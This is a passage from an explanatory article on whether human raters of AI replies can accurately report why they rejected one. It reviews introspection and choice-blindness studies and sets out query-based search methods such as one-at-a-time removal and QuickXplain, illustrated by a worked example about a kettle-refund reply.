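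A philosophy article, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), makes the more basic objection that the stockings experiment tests whether people know what caused their decision, whereas introspection concerns the decision process itself. A shopper might accurately recall thinking that the last pair looked finest without knowing why it looked that way. This distinction may defend introspection against the experiment, but a developer still needs to know what caused a rejection to decide which sentence to change.

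### Halo effects

People can also mistake an effect for a cause. Nisbett and Wilson showed students one of two interviews with a teacher who had a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other, but his appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same. Most students who saw the warm version found these attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Their overall impression of him had affected how they judged his particular qualities, which psychologists call a halo effect. Yet the students who saw the cold version insisted that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

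Halo effects are a problem for forms that ask raters to score each attribute. A rater who is annoyed that a reply about a kettle gives the wrong refund deadline might also give it a low score for fluency, and then sincerely list clumsy writing as a reason for rejecting it. Low scores on several attributes therefore don't necessarily mean that the reply has several faults.

### Choice blindness

The dispute over Nisbett and Wilson's claim soon stalled, partly because researchers had no definite examples of false explanations to compare with true ones. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to produce such examples. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked the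 person to explain the choice. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time. Counting suspicions they voiced later raises the figure to at most 26%. They noticed no more of the swaps when the two faces looked very different. The researchers named this failure to notice "choice blindness".

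Some people then gave reasons that could not have led to their choice, citing features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde woman. Others cited features that only their original choice had, such as a smile when the woman in the picture they were holding looked solemn. On average, people explained swapped and real choices with equal detail, emotion and confidence. In a follow-up, *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues ran computer analyses on 391 explanations from another 80 people. They encouraged some participants to talk for up to a minute, in case longer answers made the false explanations easier to spot, but found very few differences between explanations of swapped and real choices.

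The safer conclusion from this is that detail and confidence don't distinguish a true explanation from a false one. The 2005 paper raises the stronger possibility that people make up all their explanations. But a person can say what is attractive about almost any face, so true and false explanations might well sound alike even if people don't make them all up.

People who don't object to a swap may have missed it, or they may be too polite to mention it. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled out fear of speaking up. However, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from people's pupils and behaviour that some of them notice a swap without reporting it. Politeness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Vogel found, in a thesis at Lund University, that people missed false feedback about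 their choices even when told to look for it.

People may recall more about a choice if somebody helps them. Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment but had an expert guide people in describing some of their choices. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps. Expert interviews would be far too expensive for thousands of ratings, but a company could afford them for a small sample of important rejections.

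### Swapped AI replies

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people who compared AI replies. Wu recruited 50 participants through Prolific and gave each of them 20 pairs of replies from a public dataset. Participants saw both replies side by side, chose the better one, and had to justify half of their choices on the next page. That page showed only one reply, under a heading that identified it as the participant's choice. In four of the 20 trials, the page showed the reply the participant had rejected.

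Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. The objections came from 11 people, and the other 39 objected to none of their four swaps. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%, but this interval treats the 200 trials as independent although each person contributed four, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

Wu also classified each justification by the text it described:

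| What the justification contained | Number | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An objection to the swap | 18 | 9% | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Details of the reply the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% | A remark about Columbus's plans, which only the chosen reply described in detail |
| Details of the swapped reply | 42 | 21% | Praise for a list of steps that only the swapped reply had |
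| Nothing traceable to either reply | 71 | 35.5% | "Good response. I like it" |

The 42 justifications that described the swapped reply are the clearest cases of false reasons. One participant chose a reply that linked Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The next page instead showed the rival reply, which mistakenly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

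Of the 111 justifications that had identifiable content and no objection, 62% described the reply the person had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. Many people evidently remembered something about their choice but did not realise, or did not mention, that the text had changed. In a questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had not objected to any of the four swaps described them. "Undetected" here means that the justification contained no objection, so some of these people may have noticed the swap.

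The 71 vague justifications are hard to interpret because Wu classified only the justifications for swapped replies, and the study doesn't show how often people are equally vague about choices they did make. AI models did the classifying, and a second round of checks changed 13 of the results. Wu acknowledges that human checks on a sample would make the classifications more reliable.

The experiment is a strong reason not to trust an explanation just because it is fluent. Participants spent about as long justifying replies that had been swapped in as they did justifying replies they had chosen, and wrote about as much. The swaps happened after people had chosen, so the experiment doesn't show that the recorded choices were wrong. It also doesn't show that most ordinary reasons are false, because ordinary rating tasks don't mislead raters about what they chose.

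The swaps were probably easier to miss because participants couldn't look back at the other reply while they wrote. Wu notes that professional rating tools often keep both replies on screen. Many of the pairs may also have been close in quality, since participants agreed with the dataset's own labels only 56% of the time. Someone who thinks two replies are about equally good can sincerely praise either. A rater who has just rejected the kettle reply for its wrong deadline would be less likely to praise its accuracy a second later.

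Wu's participants also explained why a reply was good, so the experiment doesn't directly test reasons for rejection. It still suggests that, as a precaution, both replies should stay on the screen, with the rater's choice clearly marked, while the rater writes the reason.

### Reporting priorities over many choices

People are much more accurate when they describe their priorities over a long series of choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), participants made 100 choices, each between two rental homes. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

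The researchers also estimated a captured weight for each attribute, which is its influence as inferred from the person's choices. If someone nearly always picks the larger home whatever else differs, size has a high captured weight for that person. For each participant, the researchers then calculated the correlation between the nine reported weights and the nine captured weights. A correlation of 1 means the two sets follow the same pattern exactly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

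The experiment had three versions. Two used homes, first with the same pairs for everyone and then with different pairs for each person, and one used real films. Each version had about 240 participants after exclusions.

| Average correlation between reported and captured weights | Homes, same pairs | Homes, different pairs | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
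| Only the three most heavily weighted attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Observers of the same choices | 0.63 | Not tested | 0.32 |

About half of the participants in the home experiments chose based on one attribute, compared with 15% for films. Someone who considers only size can easily get a correlation of 1 by saying so, which inflates the averages. But the correlations fell only slightly when the researchers excluded these people. They also remained fairly high when the researchers considered only the most important attributes, so people weren't merely reporting which attributes they had ignored.

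The comparison with observers directly tests Nisbett and Wilson's theory. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for accurately estimating the weights behind them. The observers still did worse than the participants, who had no such incentive. People therefore seem to know something about their own choices that an outsider can't infer from common sense and the choices themselves. The results also surprised specialists. When the researchers described the home experiments to 147 decision scientists, the scientists' predictions of the correlation averaged 0.44.

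Participants were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. The researchers asked whether they had used each of three shortcuts, such as deciding on a single attribute or counting all the relevant attributes equally. Between 35% and 47% of people answered correctly about all three, compared with 17% by chance. The kettle rater's rule depends on a combination, since the rater objects to an effusive apology only when it accompanies a sales offer. The captured weights came from models that didn't include interactions between attributes, so the high correlations don't show that people can report such a rule.

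The task also made it easier for people to know their own reasons. The table named every attribute that could matter, and the instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing. A rater who reads the kettle reply, by contrast, has to find the wrong deadline first. Morris and colleagues suggest that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when nothing points it out.

Individual participants' accuracy also ranged from near-perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted it. Those characteristics included self-reflection, which was measured by questionnaire, so a company probably can't find accurate raters by asking people how well they know themselves.

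When reported and captured weights disagree, the captured weights may be at fault. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, gave 239 people 14 choices among three homes with six attributes, and repeated the task with new choices a day or two later. They first estimated how much each person valued every level of each attribute, such as each length of commute. If $U_j$ is the set of values for the levels of attribute $j$, the captured weight of that attribute is its share of the total range:

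$$w_j = 100 \times \frac{\max(U_j)-\min(U_j)}{\sum_i \left(\max(U_i)-\min(U_i)\right)}$$

For example, suppose the best commute is worth 4 points more to someone than the worst, and the ranges for all six attributes add up to 16. The commute then has a weight of 25%.

The average correlation between reported and captured weights was 0.54 in the first session. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated it across people for each attribute, so it isn't directly comparable with the figures from Morris and colleagues. The reported weights were much more stable, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two sessions. The correlation for captured weights was only 0.47, largely because people chose inconsistently. The reported weights from one session predicted about 81% of the choices in the other, compared with about 83% for the captured weights and 33% for guessing. Asking people what mattered to them therefore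 predicted their choices almost as well as fitting a statistical model to 14 of those choices.

### Ratings of AI replies in PRISM

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used the PRISM dataset to study self-reports about real conversations with AI models. Their analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 replies from 21 models. Before their first conversation, participants rated the importance of seven qualities, such as factuality, creativity and safety. In each conversation, up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant scored each answer out of 100.

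If people know their priorities, those who say they care most about factuality should give especially high scores to factual replies. The result depended on how Chen and colleagues measured each quality. They first used simple properties of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for factuality. Participants' stated priorities didn't predict how much they rewarded these properties on average.

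The researchers then measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the reply. This time, stated priorities did predict the scores. For each standard deviation by which someone gave a quality higher priority, a model's reputation for that quality counted for 0.85 points more on average, compared with 0.00 for the text measures. The effect is small on a 100-point scale. It disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the models' reputation for a different quality, so it doesn't just reflect a general liking for better models.

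The text measures may have been poor. The count of numbers and capitalised words had almost no relation to whether participants found a reply factual. Participants tended to see longer replies as more factual, although the survey never mentioned length. A developer who compared people's priorities only with the text measures might wrongly conclude that people don't know what they want.

Length was more strongly linked to scores than any other feature the researchers measured. Replies one standard deviation longer than their rivals scored 5.6 points higher, other things being equal. How people prioritized the seven qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded length, but their written comments did. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations rewarded length less, and those who had asked for longer ones rewarded it more. This held even when Chen and colleagues counted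 only comments from earlier conversations. Their automatic search found only about a fifth of such requests, so the estimate is rough.

Comments in a conversation had no detectable relation to how much length influenced the scores in that conversation. Requests about length may therefore describe a person's general taste better than they explain a particular judgment.

After each conversation, participants also rated how well their favourite first reply had done on each quality and how much that quality had mattered to their choice. How much they said a quality mattered had a standardised association of 0.55 with their rating of the reply on that quality, but only 0.01 with the matching text measure and 0.03 with length. So when people said they had chosen a reply for its factuality, they usually also rated it as factual, but the text measures didn't show what had given them that impression.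 Part of the agreement may come from the form, since participants answered both sets of questions together and the wording was very similar.

People gave fairly consistent reasons from one conversation to the next, but consistency isn't evidence of accuracy. A rater may always mention factuality because it seems like the proper reason. Checking whether one person's stated reasons are accurate would take a lot of data. Chen and colleagues found signs of stable differences between people, but with a median of six conversations per participant, they couldn't estimate individual weights reliably.

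Halo effects may also have influenced the results. Models with a good reputation for one quality tended to have one for all the others, with an average correlation of 0.92. Good models may be good at everything, or one strength may have improved people's impression of the rest.

The models in PRISM date from late 2023 and their replies had a median length of 57 words, so the preference for longer replies may not apply to the much longer ones that models now write. More importantly for studying rejections, participants gave reasons about the reply they liked best but never explained what was wrong with the others.

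### Why the results differ

Participants in the home experiments saw nine attributes for every choice and then reported on the same nine. Wu's participants had to find the relevant features in a text and describe them, and more than a third of their justifications for swapped replies contained nothing specific. A list saves people this search but doesn't guarantee accurate answers. The readers of the Updike extract also got a direct question about a particular feature, and most answered it wrongly. They had judged a single extract once and could only guess how it would have affected them without the crib. The people choosing between homes saw size and traffic vary across many pairs, which gave them far more opportunity to notice how they were choosing.

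What people's answers reveal also depends on whether the question concerns a concrete feature or an abstract quality. In PRISM, requests about length were informative about length, while priorities among broad qualities were informative about those qualities as people perceived them. Neither kind of answer was a good substitute for the other. A developer who wants to know whether raters object to bullet points should ask about them directly, because a rater who values clarity might like or dislike bullet points.

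People can know their general priorities without knowing why they rejected a particular reply. The kettle rater might say that accuracy matters most, which may be true over hundreds of replies. But if the reply at hand has the correct deadline, the rater rejected it for the apology and the sales offer. The high correlations in the home experiments therefore don't guarantee that people can explain single verdicts. People who fail to explain a single choice, as in the stockings experiment, can still know their priorities. Single verdicts are also harder to study. Nisbett and Wilson could show that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers would have chosen differently if the stockings had been in another order.

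The experiments tested different meanings of "reason", and none of them checked whether people correctly name the rule that they think a reply broke. A rater who calls the kettle reply insincere is naming a quality they perceived, and the PRISM results suggest that people's reasons are mostly of this kind. Nobody else can say better what the rater perceived. But a rater who blames the toaster offer is claiming that it caused the rejection. That claim can be wrong even if the rater is sincere, and a developer can test it by replacing the offer and asking for a new verdict.

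## Finding a minimal set of responsible features by repeated questions

A developer can also look for the reason for a rejection without asking the rater to name it. The developer shows the rater several versions of the rejected reply, each with some of its features removed, and asks only whether the rater accepts or rejects each one. The developer can then work out from the verdicts which features are responsible. This avoids relying on the rater's explanation, which could be wrong, but it requires several judgements for each rejection and relies on a few assumptions about the rater that may not hold.

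The kettle reply has eight features and therefore 256 possible versions, far too many to show anyone. If the developer chooses each version based on the previous answers, three to eight are enough.

### The formal problem

Write {A, B} for the version of the kettle reply that has features A and B, with the other six switched off. For any set of features $S$, let $p(S)$ be 1 if the rater rejects the version with exactly those features, and 0 if the rater accepts it. The search relies on two conditions:

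$$p(\emptyset)=0, \qquad S\subseteq T \;\Rightarrow\; p(S)\le p(T)$$

The equation means that the rater accepts the reply when every listed feature is off. The inequality means that rejection is monotone, so adding listed features to a rejected version never rescues it. The task is to find a minimal reason set, which in this notation is a set $X$ with

$$p(X)=1, \qquad p(X\setminus\{f\})=0 \;\text{ for every } f\in X$$

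Testing the versions of $X$ that lack just one feature is enough. Every smaller subset of $X$ is contained in one of these versions, and a monotone rater who accepts that version must accept the subset too.

Rodler (2020), in *Understanding the QuickXPlain Algorithm*, notes that the same problem comes up in many parts of computer science, such as finding a minimal group of contradictory statements in a large collection. A program usually runs the tests in those cases, so the number of tests a method needs matters even more here, where a person runs them.

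### Switching off one feature at a time

The simplest method goes through the list once. It starts with the full reply, which the rater has already rejected.

```
keep = all features
for each feature f in the list:
    show the version with every feature in keep except f
    if the rater rejects it:
        remove f from keep
return keep
```

With the kettle reply and the order A to H, the questions go as follows.

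| Question | Feature on trial | Version shown | Verdict | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, wrong deadline | {B, C, D, E, F, G, H} | Rejected | A stays off |
| 2 | B, missing order number | {C, D, E, F, G, H} | Rejected | B stays off |
| 3 | C, too long | {D, E, F, G, H} | Rejected | C stays off |
| 4 | D, bullet points | {E, F, G, H} | Rejected | D stays off |
| 5 | E, effusive apology | {F, G, H} | Accepted | E goes back on |
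| 6 | F, sales offer | {E, G, H} | Accepted | F goes back on |
| 7 | G, no link | {E, F, H} | Rejected | G stays off |
| 8 | H, informal tone | {E, F} | Rejected | H stays off |

The result is {E, F}, the apology together with the sales offer. These two features are enough for rejection because the search leaves a feature off only if the rater rejects the version without it, so the remaining features always make up a rejected version. Both features are also needed. In question 5, the rater accepted {F, G, H}. Removing E from the final set leaves {F}, which has fewer faults, so a monotone rater would accept it too. The same argument works for any feature that the search keeps.

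This method takes one question per feature, regardless of the answers. That is tolerable for eight features, but a list of 64 would require 64 questions about a single reply.

### Halving the list

If only one or two features are responsible, it is usually quicker to switch off many at once. Ulrich Junker's QuickXplain algorithm, from 2004, does this by repeatedly splitting the list in two. *Constraint Acquisition via Partial Queries* (Bessiere, Coletta and colleagues, 2013) adapted it for questions to a person. The paper's system, QuAcq, is for people who can recognise a bad timetable, say, but can't write down the rules that a good one must follow. QuAcq shows the user a timetable, and if the user rejects it, a procedure called FindScope shows parts of it until it has found a minimal group of entries that breaks a rule. Another procedure then identifies the rule. For the kettle reply, only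 FindScope matters, since the features on the list are already described as faults.

In the version below, `on` contains the features that are present while the search goes through `list`.

```
Search(on, list, ask):
    if ask is yes:
        show the version with only the features in on
        if the rater rejects it: return nothing
    if list has one feature: return that feature
    split list into first_half and second_half
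    found2 = Search(on + first_half, second_half, yes)
    found1 = Search(on + found2, first_half,
                    no if found2 is empty, otherwise yes)
    return found1 + found2

start with Search(nothing, all features, no)
```

For example, the developer first shows the rater the kettle reply with only A, B, C and D. The rater rejects it, so these four must contain a complete reason and the developer can ignore the other four. The rater also rejects {A, B}, and then {A}, so the search returns A, the wrong deadline, after three questions.

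If the rater accepts a half, the search is harder because the reason for rejection may be split between the two halves. The search then keeps the accepted half on while testing what the other half contributes. This happens when the same list is ordered from H to A.

| Question | Order A to H | Verdict | Order H to A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {A, B, C, D} | Rejected | {H, G, F, E} | Rejected |
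| 2 | {A, B} | Rejected | {H, G} | Accepted |
| 3 | {A} | Rejected | {H, G, F} | Accepted |
| 4 | | | {H, G, E} | Accepted |
| 5 | | | {F, E} | Rejected |
| Result | {A} | | {E, F} | |

In the H-to-A run, questions 3 and 4 show that neither the sales offer nor the apology is enough without the other. Question 5 shows that the informal tone and the missing link contribute nothing.

The result is minimal for much the same reason as before. The search keeps a feature only if some version is acceptable without it and unacceptable with it. That version included all the other features in the final set, so the final set is also acceptable without that feature.

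In the three-question run, the acceptable version for A is the one with all eight features off. The rater never saw that version, and the algorithm assumes it would pass. A rater who rejects AI replies on principle would also say "reject" three times, and the search would wrongly identify the refund deadline as the reason. Switching off one feature at a time avoids this mistake because it would remove all eight features and return an empty set. A developer who uses halving should therefore first show the rater the version with all eight features off, which adds one question.

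Bessiere and colleagues proved an upper limit on the number of questions. If the list has $n$ features and the search returns $k$ of them, FindScope needs at most

$$2k\log_2 n$$

If one of eight features is responsible, halving needs at most six questions. It needs all six if the order is A to H and only H is responsible. If one of 64 features is responsible, halving needs at most 12 questions, while the simpler method of switching off one feature at a time needs 64. But halving is slower when most of the features are responsible. If a rater rejected the kettle reply only when all eight features were present, halving would take 14 questions and the simpler method eight. Halving saves few questions on short lists, and the simpler method has the advantage that each version differs little from the one before.

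A developer can skip some questions by reusing earlier answers. If the rater has accepted {G, H}, the developer doesn't need to ask about {G}. In *Learning Constraints through Partial Queries*, Bessiere, Carbonnel and colleagues (2023) built a similar shortcut into QuAcq2, the successor to QuAcq. QuAcq2 skips a question if none of the rules still under consideration could lead the user to say no.

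### Why the order decides which reason comes out

The kettle reply has two minimal reason sets, {A} and {E, F}, so both are correct answers. The algorithms are only guaranteed to find one of them, and the order of the list determines which.

When the developer switches off one feature at a time, features at the start of the list are less likely to survive. The developer tests the deadline while the apology and the sales offer are both still there, so the rater still rejects the reply without it and the deadline drops out. By the time the developer tests the apology, it is the only reason left, so it stays. Halving favours the start of the list instead, because it discards the second half whenever the first half is enough. If the rater is monotone and makes no mistakes, halving from A to H always gives the same result as switching off single features from H to A. Under both methods, a feature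 survives only if the rater would accept the reply without it when the reply still contains everything earlier in the list and whatever has survived from later in the list.

A developer who cares most about factual errors could put them at the front of a halving search, so that it returns a factual reason whenever there is one. For statistics on many rejections, a random order is fairer but can still mislead. With the kettle reply, the simple method returns {E, F} only if it tests A before both E and F, which happens in a third of random orders. In the other two thirds it returns {A}. The deadline would then seem to cause twice as many rejections as the apology and sales offer together, although either reason would have been enough every time. Finding every reason for a rejection takes further searches.

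### Starting from a suspicion

Splitting the list in half makes sense if every feature is equally suspect, but usually some are more suspect than others. If a developer already suspects the wrong deadline, the obvious first step is to show {A}.

*Interactive ontology debugging* (2011) tested this idea in software that helps people find errors in an ontology, a formal description of a field's concepts and how they are related. The software asks whether particular statements should follow from the ontology and uses the answers to narrow down the possible errors. One strategy chose questions that split the remaining possibilities in half. The other used the likelihood of each possibility to choose the question whose answer was expected to be most informative. The second strategy needed significantly fewer questions, and it was better even when all the errors were equally likely.

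The rater's stated reason can also suggest which features to test. Suppose the kettle rater ticks the wrong deadline (A) and the sales offer (F). The developer shows a reply with only those two features, {A, F}, and the rater rejects it, so the stated reason is sufficient. The developer then shows {A}, and the rater rejects that too, so the sales offer wasn't needed. If the rater accepts the fully cleaned-up reply, {A} is a minimal reason set, and the developer has checked and trimmed the explanation with three judgements.

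QuAcq2 can similarly skip FindScope if users can say which part of an example is wrong, and it can skip the other search as well if they can name the broken rule. *Overcoming Over-Fitting in Constraint Acquisition via Query-Driven Interactive Refinement* (Balafas, Tsouros and colleagues, 2025) describes LLMACQ, in which a language model extracts the broken rule from the user's explanation. LLMACQ reportedly needed orders of magnitude fewer questions than QuAcq2, but it also represents what it has learned differently, so the explanations may not account for the whole reduction. If the system accepts explanations without checking them, their errors carry over into what it learns. A developer can reduce this risk and keep most of the benefit by treating the explanation as a guess and testing it with a couple of verdicts.

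### What one wrong answer does

So far the rater has been infallible. Suppose instead that each answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all eight answers in the one-at-a-time search are right is

$$0.95^8 \approx 0.66$$

About a third of the searches would contain at least one mistake. The developer could ask each question three times and take the majority verdict. This is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong:

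$$3\times 0.05^2\times 0.95 + 0.05^3 = 0.00725$$

The chance that all eight majority verdicts are right is then $0.99275^8$, or about 0.94. This takes 24 judgements instead of eight. The developer can stop after the first two answers to a question if they agree, since a third couldn't change the majority. That gives the same accuracy with about 17 judgements on average. The three-question halving search is more accurate only because it is shorter. All three of its answers are right 86% of the time without repetition, and 98% with it.

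Some mistakes do more harm than others. If the rater wrongly accepts the version in question 2 of the one-at-a-time search, the order number stays in and the result is {B, E, F}, which is still enough for rejection but includes an irrelevant feature. A wrong rejection is worse. If the rater wrongly rejects {F, G, H} in question 5, the apology drops out. No remaining version can then get the reply rejected, so the rater accepts every later version and the search returns {F, G, H}. This set isn't enough for rejection, and it includes two features that the rater doesn't mind. Occasionally a mistake is harmless. If the rater wrongly accepts the first version, the deadline stays in, everything else drops out, and the result is {A}, which is also correct. Counting that case, the search returns a true minimal reason set about 70% of the time.

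Halving is also vulnerable to rater error. If the rater wrongly accepts {A, B, C, D}, the search treats something in the other half as necessary. It returns {A, E} as the responsible features, including an apology that was harmless without the sales offer.

A final check catches many of these mistakes. The developer shows the rater the set once more on its own, then switches off each of its features in turn. For {F, G, H}, the rater would accept the whole set, which exposes the error. For {A, E}, the rater would still reject the reply without the apology.

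The calculation assumes that a rater's mistakes are independent, but they often aren't. Someone who misread the refund policy will make the same mistake three times, and someone who remembers their last answer may repeat it. Spacing out the repetitions makes raters less likely to remember their answers, but it doesn't correct a misreading.

Asking three different people raises another problem, because they may disagree without anyone having made a mistake. One rater might reject any reply with a wrong deadline, another any reply with an effusive apology, and a third any reply with a sales offer. The majority then rejects a reply only if it has at least two of these features. A search based on majority verdicts would return a pair, such as the wrong deadline and the apology, although each rater would reject a reply for a single feature. Repeated questions to one rater are better for explaining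 that rater's verdict, because answers from several raters describe the group.

### Research on mistaken and unsure users

Most research on constraint acquisition assumes that users answer correctly. *Guided Bottom-Up Interactive Constraint Acquisition* (2023) left wrong answers in interactive systems to future work, but noted that researchers had already studied them in systems that learn from a fixed set of examples. Bessiere and colleagues describe two such systems in the QuAcq2 paper. SeqAcq adopts a rule if it would exclude at least 50 of the examples that users rejected and none of those they accepted, though a developer can relax both thresholds. BayesAcq treats an accepted example as a mistake if it conflicts with a rule that more than 100 rejected examples support. Both methods need far more examples than anyone is likely to collect about one rejected reply, but they might be useful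 for finding a rater's general rules from a long history of verdicts.

More recently, Balafas and colleagues assigned each possible rule a probability and updated it with Bayes' theorem after every answer. Their system was meant to weed out rules that fit the first few examples by coincidence, but the same calculation also works for raters who sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the wrong deadline (A) is enough for rejection, and that 5% of answers are wrong. If the rater rejects {A} once, the probability rises to 95%, and a second independent rejection raises it to 99.7%. The developer can then repeat questions about the features that are still in doubt, instead of asking every question three times.

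In *Learning Symbolic Constraint Representations from Examples*, Belmecheri, Gotlieb and colleagues (2026) give up on efficient searching because a single wrong answer can invalidate the assumptions behind a search like QuAcq's and make the whole search fail. Their algorithm, FastCA, tests every possible rule separately, so a wrong answer mostly affects only the rule being tested. For the kettle reply, this would mean showing 36 versions, each with only one of the eight features or one of the 28 pairs. For a standard sudoku, FastCA has 19,440 possible rules to consider. Belmecheri and colleagues accept that people can't reliably answer thousands of questions, so they train a neural network on labelled examples to answer instead. This would largely defeat the purpose of asking raters, because the network would already have to be able to predict what the rater objects to.

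Raters may also be unsure, and a forced choice is then close to random. According to Bessiere and colleagues, Tsouros and others modified an algorithm related to QuAcq so that users could answer "I don't know". If the uncertain answers all came from one gap in the user's knowledge, the algorithm could identify the gap. A similar option would be useful for raters. Someone who doesn't know the shop's refund policy might be unsure about every version that contains the wrong deadline and no others. The developer would then know to look up the policy or ask someone else.

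*Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* (2026), the most recent of these papers, observes that nobody has yet clearly defined a realistic use for constraint acquisition from error-prone data. Rating AI outputs seems a reasonable candidate, since raters make mistakes and developers need to know their requirements.

### Features missing from the list

A search can't return a feature that isn't on the list. If an unlisted feature is enough for rejection by itself, the rater will reject even the cleaned-up reply, and the developer will at least know that something is missing. An unlisted feature that matters only in combination is harder to notice. Suppose the developer has corrected the deadline, but nobody thought to list the apology, so it appears in every version. The search returns {F}, and the developer concludes that this rater objects to any sales offer, when in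 fact the rater would accept one in a reply without the effusive apology.

Rodler's formulation of the problem separates the features under examination from a fixed background, and the resulting set is minimal only relative to that background. A record of a search should therefore include the text that stayed the same as well as the features that the search returned. It also makes sense to collect free-text comments before listing the features to examine.

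### Caveats that rescue a reply

Monotone rejection is a strong assumption, because some features that look like faults make other faults tolerable. Suppose the shop's assistant also tells the customer to open the kettle and check the fuse, and adds a long safety warning. A developer might well list the warning as a possible fault, since it makes the reply longer. But the rater rejects the fuse advice unless it comes with the warning.

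The original reply has the fuse advice, the warning and the wrong deadline, and the rater rejects it because of the deadline. The developer removes one feature at a time, starting with the warning. The rater still rejects the reply, so the warning stays out. Next the developer corrects the deadline. The rater rejects the reply again, this time because the fuse advice has no warning, so the deadline stays corrected. The search returns only the fuse advice. That advice is enough for rejection by itself, but it did no harm in the original reply. The search misses the real reason, the wrong deadline, because the developer removed the warning.

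One remedy is to include context in the definition of a feature. For example, the fault "fuse advice without a warning" behaves monotonically and isn't present in the original reply. Another is to leave caveats in place throughout the search. The developer can also test whether rejection is monotone by adding features back to the final set. If it is, the rater will reject all of these fuller versions. Here the rater would accept the fuse advice with the warning restored, which shows that the assumption fails.

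Research on AI models has run into the same difficulty. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, looked for small parts of an input that were enough for a model to reach the same decision. They masked one feature at a time, always choosing the one that made the least difference to the model's score. They continued until they had masked everything, because a score that fell below the decision threshold could rise again as more features were masked. Then they restored features in reverse order until the score was high enough. With eight features, that takes 36 evaluations for the first set. A model can supply these almost instantly and with a precise score each time, but a human rater can do neither, so for people it is more practical to prevent violations by choosing the features well.

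### Raters whose standards shift

The search assumes that verdicts given at different times come from one fixed rule, but a rater who sees several versions of the same reply learns from them. If the toaster offer disappears in one version and returns in the next, even an inattentive rater will notice it and may start to object to it.

Raters' standards can also shift as faults become rarer during a search. *When experience does not promote expertise* describes experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people judged whether coloured dots were blue or purple. As blue dots became scarce, people began to call some purple dots blue. A rater who has seen several cleaned-up versions might likewise begin to reject outputs for faults that seemed trivial at first.

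The opposite can happen too. According to *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, people who search for something rare usually become more reluctant to report it, but the direction of the change can depend on whether they are told after each answer if it was correct. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of judgements about skin lesions, participants who received such feedback became more reluctant when the targets were rare, while those without it shifted at most weakly the other way. Raters rarely get feedback on each verdict, so they are more likely to become stricter than more lenient, but the effect may be small.

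A developer can watch for drift in the rater's judgments by mixing the versions with unrelated replies and later showing the original and the fully cleaned-up reply again. If the rater now accepts the original or rejects the cleaned-up reply, the verdicts given in between are suspect.

### Tests with people

Researchers mostly evaluate search methods like these without people. *Learning Size Independent Constraint Models from Input Data* describes the interactive methods as questioning a "hypothetical user", and Belmecheri and colleagues used a neural network. Simulated users are fine for counting questions, but they can't show whether real people answer correctly or tolerate the process. Bessiere and colleagues argue that partial questions are easier for people than complete ones, because they are often very short or repeat part of an earlier question. That is plausible for a timetable with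 most entries blank, but it applies less well to an AI reply, because each reduced version is a complete reply that the rater has to read.

Rodler, Jannach and colleagues (2019) tested a question-based search with people in *Are Query-Based Ontology Debuggers Really Helping Knowledge Engineers?* Twenty-three master's students each looked for errors in two ontologies, using a written description of what each ontology should contain. The software chose the questions for one ontology, while the students had to come up with their own tests for the other. Each task began with more than 1,000 possible combinations of errors.

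| | Software chose the questions | Students devised the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions or tests | 11.6 | 13.1 |
| Average time for each | About 1.5 minutes | About 2.3 minutes |
| Average total time | 24.9 minutes | 34.0 minutes |
| Share of errors found | 91.3% | 89.1% |
| Students who found every error | 17 of 23 | 16 of 23 |

The questions saved time, but the differences in success were not statistically significant. About a quarter of the students made at least one mistake in their answers or tests. If mistakes were independent, that would imply an error rate of roughly 1% to 2.5% per answer, depending on whether the quarter refers to both tasks or one. This is lower than the 5% in the calculation above. However, the students could find every correct answer in the written description, but a rater judging the tone of an apology has no such reference.

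The students' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In an earlier study with different students, who devised all their own tests, average confidence was 83%, but only 34% found all the errors. Those who failed were slightly more confident than those who succeeded. Asking raters how sure they are is therefore unlikely to show which of their answers to check. The difficulty of the question is a better clue, since students in a separate exercise made more mistakes on statements with negations or several nested conditions. For raters, this would mean keeping the question to "accept or reject?" and avoiding forms such as "would you not have rejected this if the offer had been missing?".

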